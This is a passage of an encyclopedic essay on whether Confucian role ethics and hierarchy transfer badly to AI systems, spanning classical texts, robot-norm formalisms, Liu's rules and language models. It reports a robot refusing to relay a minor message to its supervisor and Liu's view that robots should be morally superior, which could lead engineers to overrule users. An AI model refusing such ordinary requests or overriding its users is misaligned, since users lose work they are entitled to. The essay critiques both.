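# Objections that Confucian hierarchy and fixed roles transfer badly to machines

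## The objection and the Confucian ideas behind it

Confucianism is a tradition of ethics, ritual and government that goes back to Confucius, a Chinese teacher who lived around 500 BCE. It mainly concerns how people should behave toward one another as parent and child, ruler and minister, or friend and friend. Over the past decade, some philosophers and roboticists have proposed basing the conduct of robots and other AI systems on Confucianism. Critics object that most Confucian relations are relations of rank, and that rank transfers badly to machines.

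A three-generation household has an assistant that runs the kitchen and the family calendar. The daughter-in-law has a class on Tuesday evenings and has told the assistant to schedule dinner for eight. The grandfather tells it to return dinner to its old time of six and remove the class from the calendar. If the family has put the daughter-in-law in charge of meals, she has functional authority over them, which is the right to direct an assigned task and nothing beyond it. If the assistant obeys the grandfather because he is the eldest man in the house, it shows status-sensitive deference, which means giving a person's orders or claims more weight because of social rank, whatever their merits.

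The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, covers almost exactly this household. Its chapter *Nei Ze* ("Pattern of the Family"), in James Legge's translation on the Chinese Text Project, requires a wife to serve her husband's parents as she served her own, carry out their orders without refusal or delay, and ask their permission before doing anything. A son who is fond of a wife his parents dislike should divorce her. Software that copied these rules would settle the question of the class without examining it. But the elders have duties too. They should find occasions to let the young couple rest, and should try instruction before anger. If a parent is at fault, the son should admonish them gently and more than once.

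### Roles, relations and virtues

A role in Confucian ethics is a position that one person holds toward another, together with a standard for filling it well. Rosemont and Ames (2016) write in *Confucian Role Ethics* that roles describe how people are connected but also prescribe, since one can be a good or bad spouse or teacher. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, borrow the philosopher Glen Pettigrove's distinction between thin and thick roles. "Engineer" is a thick role because it comes with duties, while "felon" is thin because it records a conviction without setting a standard for being a good felon. Confucian roles are thick, and people first learn them at home, where a child who learns to be a good son or daughter also learns the pattern for being a loyal minister later.

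The best-known list of roles is the Five Relations (*wulun*), which Mencius, a follower of Confucius in the fourth century BCE, gave in a chapter available as the Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong I*. Each pair has its own norm, here in Legge's English:

| Pair | Norm between them | Chinese term |
|---|---|---|
| Father and son | affection | *qin* |
| Sovereign and minister | righteousness | *yi* |
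| Husband and wife | attention to their separate functions | *bie* |
| Old and young | proper order | *xu* |
| Friend and friend | fidelity | *xin* |

Mencius gave the list while arguing against the teaching of Xu Xing, who held that a good prince ploughs beside his people and cooks his own meals. Mencius answered that government is a trade like pottery, which nobody can combine with farming, and that those who work with their minds govern those who work with their strength. He added that the sage-king Shun was too busy to plough, partly because he had to appoint a minister to teach the people these five relations. The list is therefore part of a defence of a ranked society. But Mencius attached each norm to the pair rather than to its lower member, and obedience is not one of the norms. Friendship looks like the only relation between equals, although Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian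 Robot Ethics*, cite David Hall and Roger Ames for the view that it is hierarchical too, since friends differ in moral excellence and the better one helps the other to improve.

Three virtues govern how people fill these roles. *Ren*, the central Confucian virtue, is humaneness or benevolence. On Zhu and colleagues' 2019 account, a father acquires it by dealing with his daughter, not by reading about fatherhood. Rosemont and Ames go further and treat *ren* as something people do together, a quality of conduct more than of the individual. *Li* is ritual propriety, the shared forms through which people carry out their roles, from the three years of mourning for a parent to the tone of voice used with an elder. *Yi* is rightness, or what is fitting in a situation even against a superior's wish. Mencius made it the norm between sovereign and minister. In the household with the calendar, *ren*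 bears on how the assistant's answer to the grandfather affects the two people who have to eat dinner together, *li* on how the assistant addresses him if it declines his order, and *yi* on whether it should decline.

### How role ethics differs from rules and rights

The Confucian role ethics relevant to machines is a modern reading of these ideas by the American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont. Rosemont suggested in 1991 that Western readers would understand early Confucian texts better if they thought of the people in them as bearers of roles rather than holders of rights. While translating the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the two found many passages on people in their roles but none that described those people in terms of freedom or autonomy. They eventually gave up the idea of the autonomous individual altogether. Their role ethics, which critics now suspect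 of bringing rank into machines, began partly as a protest against inequality. Ames and Rosemont hold that a morality founded on individual freedom always leaves libertarians with a respectable argument against redistribution, and that equality and social justice suffer as a result.

Confucian role ethics differs most sharply from other theories in where its standard of right action comes from. Kantian ethics judges an act by whether everyone could act on the same rule, and utilitarianism by adding up welfare. The philosopher Stephen Angle explains in *On Confucian Role Ethics* that both rest on a principle independent of the agent's everyday life, whereas Ames holds that Confucians have no such principle and find meaning in the network of relationships itself. Under a theory of rights, the evening of the Tuesday class belongs to the daughter-in-law, and the grandfather has no say in it.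 A utilitarian would weigh the class against the early dinner. A role ethicist would ask what a good grandfather may expect of a daughter-in-law, and she of him, in this family with its particular history. The role ethicist may well reach the same verdict, but it depends much more on what the family already takes a good daughter-in-law to be.

Designers turned to role ethics because general rules cope poorly with the variety of situations in which robots meet people, and because a robot nearly always has an assigned job in relation to somebody. In *The Confucian Matador* (2020), Williams, Zhu and colleagues give four reasons for turning to it. The first is its focus on "hierarchically structured relational roles", which they expect to govern how robots fit into human society. More recently, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the question of how systems trained by reward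 could learn role obligations inspired by *ren*.

### The objection step by step

What attracted Williams and colleagues, the fit between a ranked ethic and a machine that takes orders, is what worries the critics. Their complaints combine into one argument:

1. The Confucian tradition ranks people. It sets parents over children, rulers over ministers, husbands over wives and the old over the young, and it gives the two sides different duties.
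2. An AI system built on the tradition must represent these relations in order to act on them, and so must represent the ranks.
3. Among human beings other things soften rank: affection, embarrassment, remonstrance (the duty of a subordinate to tell a superior that he is wrong), and the passage of time, which turns many sons into fathers. A machine lacks them.
4. Therefore a machine built on the tradition hardens rank. It applies rank more rigidly than the people around it would, and harms some of them by doing so.

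Mencius's remarks on those who work with their minds and those who work with their muscles make it hard to deny that the Confucian tradition ranks people. It is less clear whether it ranks their worth or only their positions. Mencius also believed, as Zhu and colleagues noted in 2019, that all human beings have the same potential to become good. He encouraged a young prince by quoting a man who saw no reason to stand in awe of others, since they were men and so was he. On this view, rank attaches to positions and not to human worth, though that may be little comfort to people in low positions, such as daughters-in-law.

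The step from relations to ranks can also be doubted, because a designer chooses which relations to write down, and some are between equals. Zhu and colleagues' 2021 list of relations for robots, for example, includes that of teammate to teammate. The critic can answer that the designer has less choice than it seems, because the most prominent principle proposed, in Liu's *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, is that a robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role.

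The objection depends mostly on the claim that affection and remonstrance soften human hierarchy, because without it the machine would be no worse than the household it joined. Some proponents of the Confucian approach come close to granting this claim. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a nurse who knows only how to follow rules can never be a truly caring one, and that emotional engagement shows a person's commitment to a role. By that standard, a machine without feelings would perform its role only outwardly. Critics can overrate how much human hierarchy is softened, though. In the *Nei Ze*, a son whose parent beats him until he bleeds for remonstrating should feel no resentment and become more reverential still. The objection also assumes, though critics seldom say so, that designers will not replace either affection or remonstrance with anything. Williams and colleagues at least intend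 to do so, since the Confucian literature on the duty to remonstrate was another of their four reasons for choosing this framework.

### Texts, institutions and living philosophers

"The Confucian tradition" can mean three things, and much of the dispute comes from shifting between them. The first is a body of texts, including the *Analects*, the *Mencius* and the *Book of Rites*, which many people wrote and edited over centuries and which do not always agree. The second is the set of institutions that rulers and families built in Confucianism's name in imperial China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, such as the examinations that selected Chinese officials until 1905. This second group also includes conduct manuals. Kaibara Ekiken's *Greater Learning for Women*, an early modern Japanese handbook published in English in 1914, describes a girl's destiny as entering a new home and living "in submission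 to her father-in-law". Scholars still dispute whether the Three Bonds, the doctrine that ruler, father and husband are the guiding cord for minister, son and wife, belong with the early teaching or with the empire. The third is present-day Confucian philosophy, whose writers select from the tradition and revise it. Rosemont and Ames, for example, offer a role ethics "suitably modified for our modern sensibilities".

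An objection to classical Confucian texts, to modern philosophers' proposals or to historical practice may not apply to the other two. The rule about divorcing a wife whom one's parents dislike is good evidence about a classical text, but not about what Rosemont and Ames recommend. Nor can we learn from their intentions how a young wife lived in eighteenth-century Japan. A critic who quotes the *Book of Rites* against a robot built in Colorado, where Williams and Zhu worked, needs to explain how the text shaped the robot.

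### Four harms and three replies

Critics allege four harms, and a system could cause any one of them without the others. The plainest is deference to rank, as when the assistant cancels the mother's class because the grandfather is senior. Gendered duty is a separate harm because it can occur where seniority plays no part. Suppose her teenage son had the class, and the assistant moved dinner for him without complaint from anyone. The son ranks below his mother by age, so only an idea of what women owe the household could explain the difference. This charge no longer comes only from outsiders. Tom Williams, one of the approach's main proponents, and Yifei Zhu describe the history of Confucian role ethics as "mired by strict patriarchal origins" and look to feminism for a correction (Williams and Zhu, 2026).

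Conformity does not require an order. Even if the grandfather never mentions dinner, the assistant may schedule it for six every Tuesday because similar households do. The philosopher Kathleen Higgins, whose criticism Zhu and colleagues discuss in their 2021 paper, worries that strong demands to conform to roles can oppress sexual minorities and others who live their roles in unusual ways. In *Role Ethics and Criticism*, Angle isolates the difficulty with a deliberately crude version of the theory, in which a person in a role should simply be like others in that role. He then asks whether the full theory gives anyone enough basis to criticise how people live their roles.

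One political fear is that Confucian language about order and harmony lends respectability to an authoritarian government and the AI systems it runs. Bay (2021), in *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology*, warns that bringing Confucian virtue ethics into technology may strengthen hierarchies, widen inequities and challenge the democratic process. Some defenders build their case around this danger. *The Confucian Counsellor* contrasts a humane Confucian adviser with the surveillance technologies of the People's Republic of China, which it calls "new Legalist" after the ancient school that relied on law and punishment, and presents the adviser as a way to avoid authoritarian capture. By contrast, Daniel A. Bell, a political theorist who co-wrote *Just Hierarchy*, asks in an essay for Georgetown University's Berkley Center how Confucian and Communist ideals might together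 inform the design of AI.

Defenders have three replies, which they made about people before anyone applied them to machines. One is reciprocity, the claim that a role binds both parties. In *Li Lou I* (Chinese Text Project), Mencius gave duties to both the sovereign and the minister, and he warned that a ruler who carries oppression to the extreme will be killed. By this reasoning, the grandfather also owes the daughter-in-law something, and his order counts for less if he has not fulfilled that duty.

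One reply is that roles can be revised because they have no fixed content. The philosopher Peimin Ni, defending Ames and Rosemont, holds that role ethics works out right and wrong in the dealings of particular people rather than by preset standards for abstract roles. For example, if a family has come to think of a daughter-in-law as someone who takes classes, then her role now includes taking classes.

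If *ren* limits roles, no role can require inhumane conduct. The classical support for this limit is a saying that Mencius attributed to Confucius, that there are only two courses, *ren* and its opposite. Defenders disagree about whether the limit is already part of the roles or has to come from elsewhere. Bell, though sympathetic to hierarchy, thinks it has to come from elsewhere. He argues that roles change over time and conflict with one another, so people need moral standards outside them. In his view, a role's demands hold only as long as they do not violate fundamental principles such as human rights.

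## How Confucian roles are written into machines and where rank enters

To build a machine that acts on Confucian roles, a programmer has to write down which roles exist, what each one requires and who holds it. *The Confucian Matador*, by Williams and colleagues, is partly a polemic and partly an early sketch of how to do this. The "mechanical bull" of its subtitle is the language model, at that time GPT-2, which in their view puts out whatever text is statistically likely, true or not. They wanted robots whose moral remarks rest on reasoning that somebody can check.

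Williams and colleagues describe three ways to make a robot Confucian. A designer can build roles into the data structures it reasons with, have it mention roles when it speaks, or judge its conduct by Confucian aims, such as the moral growth of its users, regardless of how it works internally. These choices are independent, so a robot could weigh rank in its reasoning and never mention it. The assistant in the three-generation household could move dinner because the grandfather is the eldest, and announce only that dinner is at six. Williams and colleagues accept that designers may have to choose between the explanation that works best on people and the one that reflects how the robot decided.

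### Five relations for robots

Of the Five Relations, only friendship clearly applies to robots, in the authors' view. They propose a new set, which designers can extend for a particular job:

| Pair | Basis | Equal? | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and ownee | property | no | an elderly person and a personal service robot |
| Supervisor and subordinate | position in an organisation | no | an employee who gives a robot a cleaning task |
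| Adept and novice | competence | no | a child and a robot tutor |
| Teammates | position in an organisation | yes | a robot working beside an astronaut |
| Friends | social bond | yes | a child in hospital and a robot companion |

Another reason Zhu and colleagues later gave for dropping the old pairs is that some impose "sexist hierarchies". They also noted that the inequality between adept and novice can change as the novice learns, whereas in ownership the robot is always the one owned.

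Three of the five new pairs are unequal, but the robot is a party to each, and is normally the lower party in two of the three. Few critics object to a dishwasher ranking below its owner, an inequality that Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts as morally justified. They object to rank among the people, which enters when several people give the robot orders and it has to work out whose subordinate it is. Suppose the grandfather paid for the assistant and the daughter-in-law runs the meals. He is then its owner and she is its supervisor, and the list does not settle whose orders prevail. If the owner's do, the old household order can return, because the senior man is often the one with the money.

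Williams and colleagues think it may still be useful for robots to recognise the traditional Confucian relations among the humans around them, with the norms between spouses revised.

### The norm format

The design writes a person in a role as `Role(Ag)`, where `Ag` stands for an agent, so that `Student(Jake)` means that Jake is a student. A norm has this form:

`N := R ∧ C ⇒ A`

`N` is the norm and `:=` means "is defined as". `R` is a set of people or robots in their roles, with at least one member. `C` is a set of conditions in the situation, and may be empty. `∧` means "and", `⇒` means "implies", and `A` is the action that suits the role. In the paper's example, a police officer who is on duty can issue a ticket to a driver who is speeding. The officer and the driver make up `R`, being on duty and speeding make up `C`, and issuing the ticket is `A`.

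The authors admit that this misses something Confucian. A person can simply be a police officer, but a father has to be the father *of* somebody. They therefore suggest writing roles in pairs, `role_of(A, B)` and `inverse_role_of(B, A)`, where `A` and `B` are now the two parties. Software can infer such pairs from facts. If X teaches a course and Y enrols in it, X is Y's teacher and Y is X's student. The duties attached to these roles can't be inferred from the same facts. Somebody has to write one norm for the teacher and another for the student, and nothing in the format prevents a designer from writing the student's duties and forgetting the teacher's.

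Finally, each part of the norm carries an interval:

`N[αN, βN] := R[αR, βR] ∧ C[αC, βC] ⇒ A[αA, βA]`

In each pair, `α` is the lower bound on a probability and `β` is the upper bound. The subscript shows which part they belong to. The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that distinguishes ignorance from disbelief. If the claim that the daughter-in-law is in charge of meals has the interval [0.60, 0.90], then 0.60 of the evidence supports it, 0.10 counts against it, and 0.30 does neither.

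### The household in numbers

Let G be the grandfather, D the daughter-in-law and M the machine. Two norms compete for Tuesday's dinner. The first gives weight to age, and the second to an assigned task:

`{elder_of(G, D), younger_of(D, G)} ∧ {asks(G, dinner_at_6)} ⇒ schedule(M, dinner_at_6)`

`{supervisor_of(D, M), subordinate_of(M, D)} ∧ {asks(D, dinner_at_8)} ⇒ schedule(M, dinner_at_8)`

Suppose the machine can tell easily who is older. It has heard only once, in passing, that D plans the meals. Suppose also that the designer trusts the norm about assigned tasks more than the norm about elders. With invented numbers, and treating the parts as independent so that they can simply be multiplied, the support for each action comes out as follows:

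| | Six o'clock, for the elder | Eight o'clock, for the meal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Relation, `R` | [0.98, 1.00] | [0.60, 0.90] |
| Request, `C` | [0.95, 1.00] | [0.95, 1.00] |
| Norm, `N` | [0.80, 0.90] | [0.90, 1.00] |
| Support for the action, `A` | [0.74, 0.90] | [0.51, 0.90] |

A machine that acts on the higher lower bound schedules dinner for six o'clock, although its designer gave the norm about elders less weight. This happens because seniority is easier to detect than functional authority. Grey hair, a deep voice and the word "Grandpa" all indicate seniority, while functional authority often rests on a conversation that the machine did not hear. If the family tells the assistant plainly that D plans the meals, so that the relation rises to [0.95, 1.00], the support for eight o'clock becomes [0.81, 1.00] and she can still attend her class.

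Rank can enter this calculation in three places, one of which is the list of roles. A machine with no `elder_of` in its vocabulary cannot apply a norm about elders, no matter how the family behaves, so leaving the term out protects D more reliably than any adjustment to the numbers.

Rank can also enter through the norm attached to a role. Being someone's elder is a fact about age, and it could just as well trigger a norm that the machine should speak more slowly. The designer decides whether it triggers obedience, or the machine learns this from the people around it. Zhu and colleagues recommend a mixture of design and learning in their 2021 paper. They imagine a companion robot that arrives at Tina's home with general obligations, which it refines or drops as it learns her goals and habits. Tina seems to live alone, but in a household of three generations, a machine that learns from habit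 also learns who usually gives way to whom.

Rank can enter, lastly, when the robot classifies the people present. Williams and colleagues allow a designer to tie a role to named individuals or to a whole class, and they suggest that a service robot in a public place may have to treat anyone identifiable as a customer as its supervisor. If such a robot recognised customers by their clothes, it would take orders more readily from the well dressed, even though nobody had written a norm about wealth.

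### Doubt about facts and doubt about justice

The paper introduces the intervals because a robot can never be certain that its knowledge of its surroundings is accurate. That explains the intervals on `R` and `C`, but the one on the norm is harder to interpret. A lower bound of 0.80 on the norm about elders could mean that the household probably follows such a norm, or that such a norm is probably right.

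On a factual reading, the machine can gather evidence by watching family dinners. The number rises the more regularly the family defers to the grandfather, so even a thoroughly unjust norm gets a number close to certainty if everybody obeys it.

The mathematics works on a moral reading, since a person can be 60 per cent confident of a moral claim. But dinners are then the wrong evidence, and the format has no place for moral arguments, which would be the right evidence. Multiplication also handles moral doubt badly, because D's class can end up depending on how clearly somebody once spoke near the kitchen speaker. Suppose the designer comes to think that the norm about elders may well be unjust and cuts its lower bound to 0.50. The support for six o'clock falls to 0.47, just under the 0.51 for eight. If the remark about who plans the meals had been slightly less clear, so that the relation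 stood at 0.50 instead of 0.60, the figure for eight would be 0.43 and the doubtful norm would win again.

An interval can thus record a moral doubt that a person already has, but the machine cannot derive that doubt from evidence about the household, and it will weigh the doubt against the quality of its microphone. A designer who thinks the norm unjust would do better to delete it. The design allows for moral judgment at an earlier step, before any norm is in place, when the designer decides which actions count as benevolent for a given role. *Ren* would apply at that step. Williams and colleagues suggest that the designer might borrow a utilitarian calculation or a set of moral rules to make this decision, so the moral standard can come from outside the roles, much as Bell thinks it must.

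### A working version

The 2020 paper offered only preliminary representations. Two years later, Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, described the first system that ran. It drops the intervals and adds an explicit verdict:

`N := C ∧ Rel(ai, aj, Rolei, Rolej) ⇒ D Act(a, γ)`

`Rel` means that the agents `ai` and `aj` stand in a relation in which they hold the roles `Rolei` and `Rolej`. `Act(a, γ)` is the action `γ` by the actor `a`, who is one of the two agents. `D` is the label obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and `C` again holds the conditions. Before the robot acts, the program looks up every norm that forbids the action and whose conditions and relation are in its store of facts. If it finds any, the robot refuses and can use those norms to explain why.

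The formula need not mention the person who gives the order. It relates the robot to whoever the action affects. A designer could write that a good assistant does not delete an appointment of someone it serves while she still wants to keep it, and the program would then refuse both the grandfather and the teenage son. This counts against the claim that a machine must obey the ranks it represents. But by default, if nobody has written a norm about appointments, the search returns an empty list and the program deletes the class from the calendar.

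One of the norms that Wen and colleagues wrote shows how easily rank can enter a robot's role. In an office scene, someone asks the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. The robot refuses, saying that Riley is its supervisor and that a good subordinate does not give commands to a supervisor. The norm could be about functional authority, since assigning Riley's work is not the robot's job, but the robot was only asked to pass on a message. A robot that cannot pass a minor request to its superior seems poorly prepared for remonstrance, which was one of the attractions of Confucian ethics. Wen and colleagues warn more broadly that the norms in any such system may represent only the values and goals of people in power, and they call for work on how to elicit norms from marginalised groups.

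### What people make of role-based refusals

Robots may influence moral judgement even when they say very little. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated an unethical act as more permissible after a robot asked for clarification of the command to do it. An assistant that answers the grandfather with "Do you mean the class on Tuesday?" may already have suggested that removing the class is acceptable.

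*The Confucian Matador* uses as its case study a small comparison by Ruchen Wen and others, in which a robot instructor was asked to help with cheating. In one version the robot appealed to a rule, saying that this would be cheating and that cheating is wrong. In the other it appealed to its role, saying "A good instructor wouldn't do that." The researchers also varied whether the robot responded with a question, a refusal or a rebuke. Role-based wording seemed to make the robot look more successful in its role, but it may have done less to make people mindful of what they were asking. Zhu and colleagues, reporting the same preliminary results in 2019, had found no sign of the greater self-reflection they expected, and thought that culture, context or too little time might have hidden it. Later, Wen, Kim and Phillips found that reflection exercises may make role-based language more effective.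 The early result is awkward for the design because self-cultivation is supposed to be the Confucian advantage, and on this evidence people need separate prompting to reflect.

Wen and colleagues used the 2022 system for a larger test. They showed 120 people online four videos each, in which a robot refused a command and gave no reason, a reason based on the situation, a reason based on its role, or both. Refusals without a reason generally did worst. When the robot was a subordinate, as in the scene with Riley, people judged it more reliable and capable if it cited its role than if it cited only the situation. When it was a teacher refusing to give out exam answers, the order was reversed.

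Wen and colleagues rejected the explanation that people like machines that defer and dislike machines that assert rank, because participants had no objection when the teacher robot cited its role and the exam together. They suspect that the individual sentences explain the results. "I'm in the workplace" is a weak reason for leaving Riley alone, whereas "you are taking an exam" is a good reason for withholding answers. Participants also did not know the roles before each video began, so mentioning the role told them something new.

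### Liu's rules

JeeLoo Liu's proposal looks much simpler. In the version that Williams and colleagues discuss, which dates from 2017, it has three rules:

1. A robot must "first and foremost" fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not impose on people what they would find most displeasing or least prefer, when other options are available.
3. It must help people who are trying to improve morally, unless this would break the first two rules, and it must refuse to help with projects that would bring out people's evil qualities or produce immorality.

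Liu derives the first rule, which sounds like obedience, from a reading of loyalty as something people owe to their roles and the duties that come with them. On this reading, loyalty to a ruler includes offering counsel. Liu puts the role first to confine machines that might become very powerful. In Liu's view, a health-care robot should give care and should not decide whether a patient's life is worth keeping. A driverless car should protect its driver, even if swerving into a tree would save a school bus. When a runaway trolley threatens five people and a switch would send it toward one, a robot that drives the trolley should pull the switch, while a robot that happens to be passing should do nothing. Liu's rule is closer to functional authority than to deference, because the role limits what the machine may do.

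It does not limit what the person assigning the role may do, and none of the three rules tests whether the role is acceptable. If the grandfather assigned the assistant the role of enforcing dinner at six and reporting absences, the refusal clause in the third rule might apply, but the words "first and foremost" appear to give the role priority.

In the ordinary version of the case, the machine's assigned role is to run the kitchen and the calendar. That role does not settle whose dinner time to use, so the machine applies the rule about displeasure. A late dinner may upset a grandfather who has had his way for forty years far more than a missed class upsets a daughter-in-law who has learned to expect little. A machine that compares their displeasure would then choose his dinner time, and rank would affect the decision even though the program contains no norm about age.

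Williams and colleagues criticise the rules on other grounds, comparing them to the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction from 1942. They argue that nearly seventy years of research, and Asimov's own plots, suggest that a handful of universal principles is too ambiguous and too hard to compute to make a robot moral. They would keep Liu's rules as questions for designers to ask about a robot's behaviour, the first being whether it fulfils its assigned role. They therefore do not challenge the priority of the role.

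Liu's 2023 chapter partly answers these objections by combining general principles with learning from examples. It also expands the three rules to seven, adding trustworthiness, flexible judgement, humility and respect. Liu deliberately leaves out filial piety, regarding it as a one-way devotion of children to parents, and thinks that such an exclusive bond between a robot and its designer or adoptive family could endanger society. This omission removes one obvious way for family rank to enter the rules. The rules on humility and respect partly restore it, since Liu wants them to rule out robots that are dismissive or "defiant", and a grandfather may well see any refusal as defiant.

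### Bay's four challenges

Relatives and employers assign roles to machines, but in practice a technology company makes many of these decisions before the machine reaches its user. The communication scholar Morten Bay focuses his criticism on this corporate influence. He argues that writers on Confucian virtue ethics and technology have dealt inadequately with four problems. They have not shown that the ethic applies to technology in general, they have neglected collective ethics, and they have overlooked how overconfident technology corporations already are about what they know. The fourth problem is that adopting Confucian virtue ethics would make this overconfidence worse. Bay allows that the approach may bring some benefits and does not argue directly for abandoning it. But he lists stronger hierarchies, more prediction of people's behaviour, more collection of personal data and more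 violations of privacy among the outcomes that could outweigh those benefits.

These challenges are theoretical, and Bay does not measure their effects in any company. The designs described above make some of them more plausible. A machine that acts on relations has to store who is whose wife, child and supervisor, so a role-based assistant needs more intimate data than one that treats every user alike. A passage in Liu's chapter, published two years after Bay's article, also fits the worry about overconfidence. Liu calls the Confucian model "moral elitist" and prefers it to other kinds of virtue ethics because it aims to cultivate "superior" beings above the masses. Liu also argues that designers should make robots morally better than people. An engineer who accepted this might feel entitled to overrule many users.

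To show that Confucian ideas amplify a company's overconfidence, a critic would have to show that talk of cultivation and superior persons encourages certainty more than talk of welfare or rights does. A company convinced that it had computed the greatest happiness could be just as sure of itself. Confucian writing also includes advice against overconfidence, such as Liu's own rule that a robot should be humble, although that rule applies to the robot and not to the company that makes it.

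### Language models

Household assistants can now run on language models, the technology that *The Confucian Matador* was written to resist. These models learn from an enormous amount of text how people in various roles behave, and need not contain a list of roles or base of norms. Further training and written instructions then shape their answers.

Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, thinks that ChatGPT and Gemini are less Confucian than they should be because developers do not train them for specific roles and relations. In Seok's account, the systems therefore treat everyone generically and anonymously, under universal standards of conduct. Seok would like them to learn role-specific duties as a user's friend, adviser or companion. A critic of hierarchy would see the anonymity as a safeguard, because a model with no information about which of two users is the grandfather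 cannot favour him on that basis.

This safeguard is weak, however, because rank can enter here in three ways that correspond to those in a coded system. Instructions can supply the list of roles, for instance by telling the model that it serves a family headed by the grandfather. The norms can come from the training text, which includes many novels, advice columns and scriptures about what a good daughter-in-law does. The model can classify people from a form of address or a mention of grandchildren.

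The biggest difference is that rank is harder to find and remove in a language model. In the 2022 system, an engineer can search the norm base for the rule about supervisors and delete it. A language model has no single rule to delete, and an instruction to ignore age may not override what it has learned. It also doesn't give separate intervals for the relation and the norm, so if it schedules dinner for six, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether it misidentified who plans the meals or learned that elders decide. They have to test for deference by changing the speaker's status while keeping the request the same.

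The objection also applies differently to coded systems and language models. In a coded system, a designer has chosen to include Confucian rank, and one who dislikes it can choose another ethic. A language model trained on the world's writing has learned from both the *Book of Rites* and Victorian household manuals, so it may defer to the grandfather even if its developers know nothing about Confucianism.

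## Whether the Three Bonds are Confucian teaching or imperial doctrine

Many defenders of Confucianism answer the charge that it teaches submission by arguing that Confucius and Mencius taught mutual duties. They say scholars serving the emperors of the Han dynasty (202 BCE to 220 CE) turned these into one-way obedience. On this view, called the accretion thesis, a designer can build a machine on the early teaching and leave out the imperial addition, the Three Bonds. The Three Bonds make ruler, father and husband the *gang* of minister, son and wife. A *gang* is the head rope that opens and closes the meshes of a net.

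A late date for the phrase is not enough to prove the thesis, which also requires that the duties themselves changed. Reciprocal duties are easily confused with conditional ones. Duties are reciprocal if both parties have some, and conditional if one party's failure releases the other. The duties in a sale are both, since a buyer who gets no goods need not pay. Hosts and guests also have reciprocal duties, but a guest with a rude host still may not steal from him.

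| Text | Duty of the superior | Duty of the subordinate | Does a breach release the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analects* 3.19 | employ ministers according to *li* | serve with loyalty | disputed |
| *Analects* 12.11 | be a true ruler or father | be a true minister or son | not stated |
| *Mencius* 3A4 | keep the norm of the pair | keep the same norm | not stated |
| *Han Feizi*, chapter 51 | nurture ministers and keep hold of power | serve and support the superior | no |
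| *Luxuriant Dew*, chapters 43 and 53 | shelter and foster, as heaven does | assist, and claim no credit | not stated, though another chapter defends overthrowing tyrants |
| *Baihutong* | unite, teach and provide | serve, and remonstrate when the superior is wrong | a minister may leave, a son may not, a wife only in extreme cases |

### Before the Han

In *Analects* 3.19, Duke Ding of Lu asks about rulers and ministers, and Confucius answers that a ruler should employ his ministers according to *li* and that they should serve him with loyalty. The Chinese has no "if" between the two clauses, and commentators have disagreed about whether to supply one. Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century philosopher whose commentaries later became the standard for the examinations, quotes both opinions. One commentator he quotes reasons that *yi* joins ruler and minister, so ministers are loyal when the ruler treats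 them with *li*. Another tells ministers to worry about their own lack of loyalty, not the ruler's lack of *li*.

*Analects* 12.11 leaves the question just as open. When another duke asks about government, Confucius says that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. This sets a standard for every position, including the ruler's, but Confucius does not say what a minister may do when the ruler falls short of it. Mencius does not address this in his list of the Five Relations either, though he is blunter about bad rulers elsewhere.

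The accretion thesis has better support in the *Six Virtues* (*Liu de*), a bamboo manuscript found in 1993 at Guodian in a tomb from about 300 BCE. The *Six Virtues* covers the same three pairs as the later Three Bonds. It places father and son inside the family and ruler and minister outside it, and it puts the inside first, so a man may cut short his mourning for a ruler on his father's account but not the reverse. Han writers lost this priority when they fitted all three pairs into one cosmic scheme, and the ruler rose to the father's level or above it. But the *Six Virtues* already has husbands lead and wives follow, and rulers employ and ministers serve. The manuscript is therefore evidence of an early Confucianism that gave the ruler less power but still had ranks.

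In Chinese Notes' translation of *The Classic of Filial Piety 孝經*, another early text, probably written before the Han, officers revere their ruler as much as their father, and serving a ruler with filial piety is loyalty. But Confucius also loses patience with a disciple who takes filial piety to mean doing whatever one's father orders. He says a son must remonstrate when his father is about to do wrong, and a minister must do the same with his ruler.

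*Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines 2013) traces the first known statement of the Three Bonds to an opponent of the Confucians, the Legalist Han Fei, who died in 233 BCE. It appears in "Loyalty and Filiality", a chapter of his collected essays, the *Han Feizi*. Han Fei writes that the world is in order when ministers serve rulers, sons serve fathers and wives serve husbands, and in chaos when they do not. He adds that when the world is in order, ministers will not dare to encroach on even a worthless ruler. He expects a clear-sighted ruler to nurture his ministers, but a ruler who fails to do so loses nothing.

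In the chapter, Han Fei attacks Confucian heroes. Yao gave his throne to his minister Shun because Shun was worthy of it, and Tang and Wu overthrew tyrants. Han Fei calls Tang and Wu murderers of their masters. His argument depends on values his readers already held, and Pines points out that elsewhere he dismisses filial piety as politically subversive. On Pines's reading, Han Fei accepts loyalty and filial piety in principle but invokes them here mainly because they are useful against people who admire rebels. Pines also sees no good reason to credit these values to any single school. He finds that nearly all thinkers of the period believed in strong monarchy, and that Confucian ritualists placed the ruler at the top of the ritual order. Removing only the Legalist contribution from later Confucianism would therefore leave much of its support for monarchy in place.

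### The Han texts

The *Luxuriant Dew of the Spring and Autumn Annals* brought the three pairs into a Confucian theory of the cosmos. The book is traditionally attributed to Dong Zhongshu, a scholar of the second century BCE. But the Han imperial catalogue lists no book of that title, and many scholars think later editors compiled it from the work of several writers. Some particularly doubt that Dong wrote the chapters on *yin* and *yang*, which are the relevant ones here. If he did not, he may not have taught the Three Bonds, but the doctrine would be no older and the accretion thesis no weaker.

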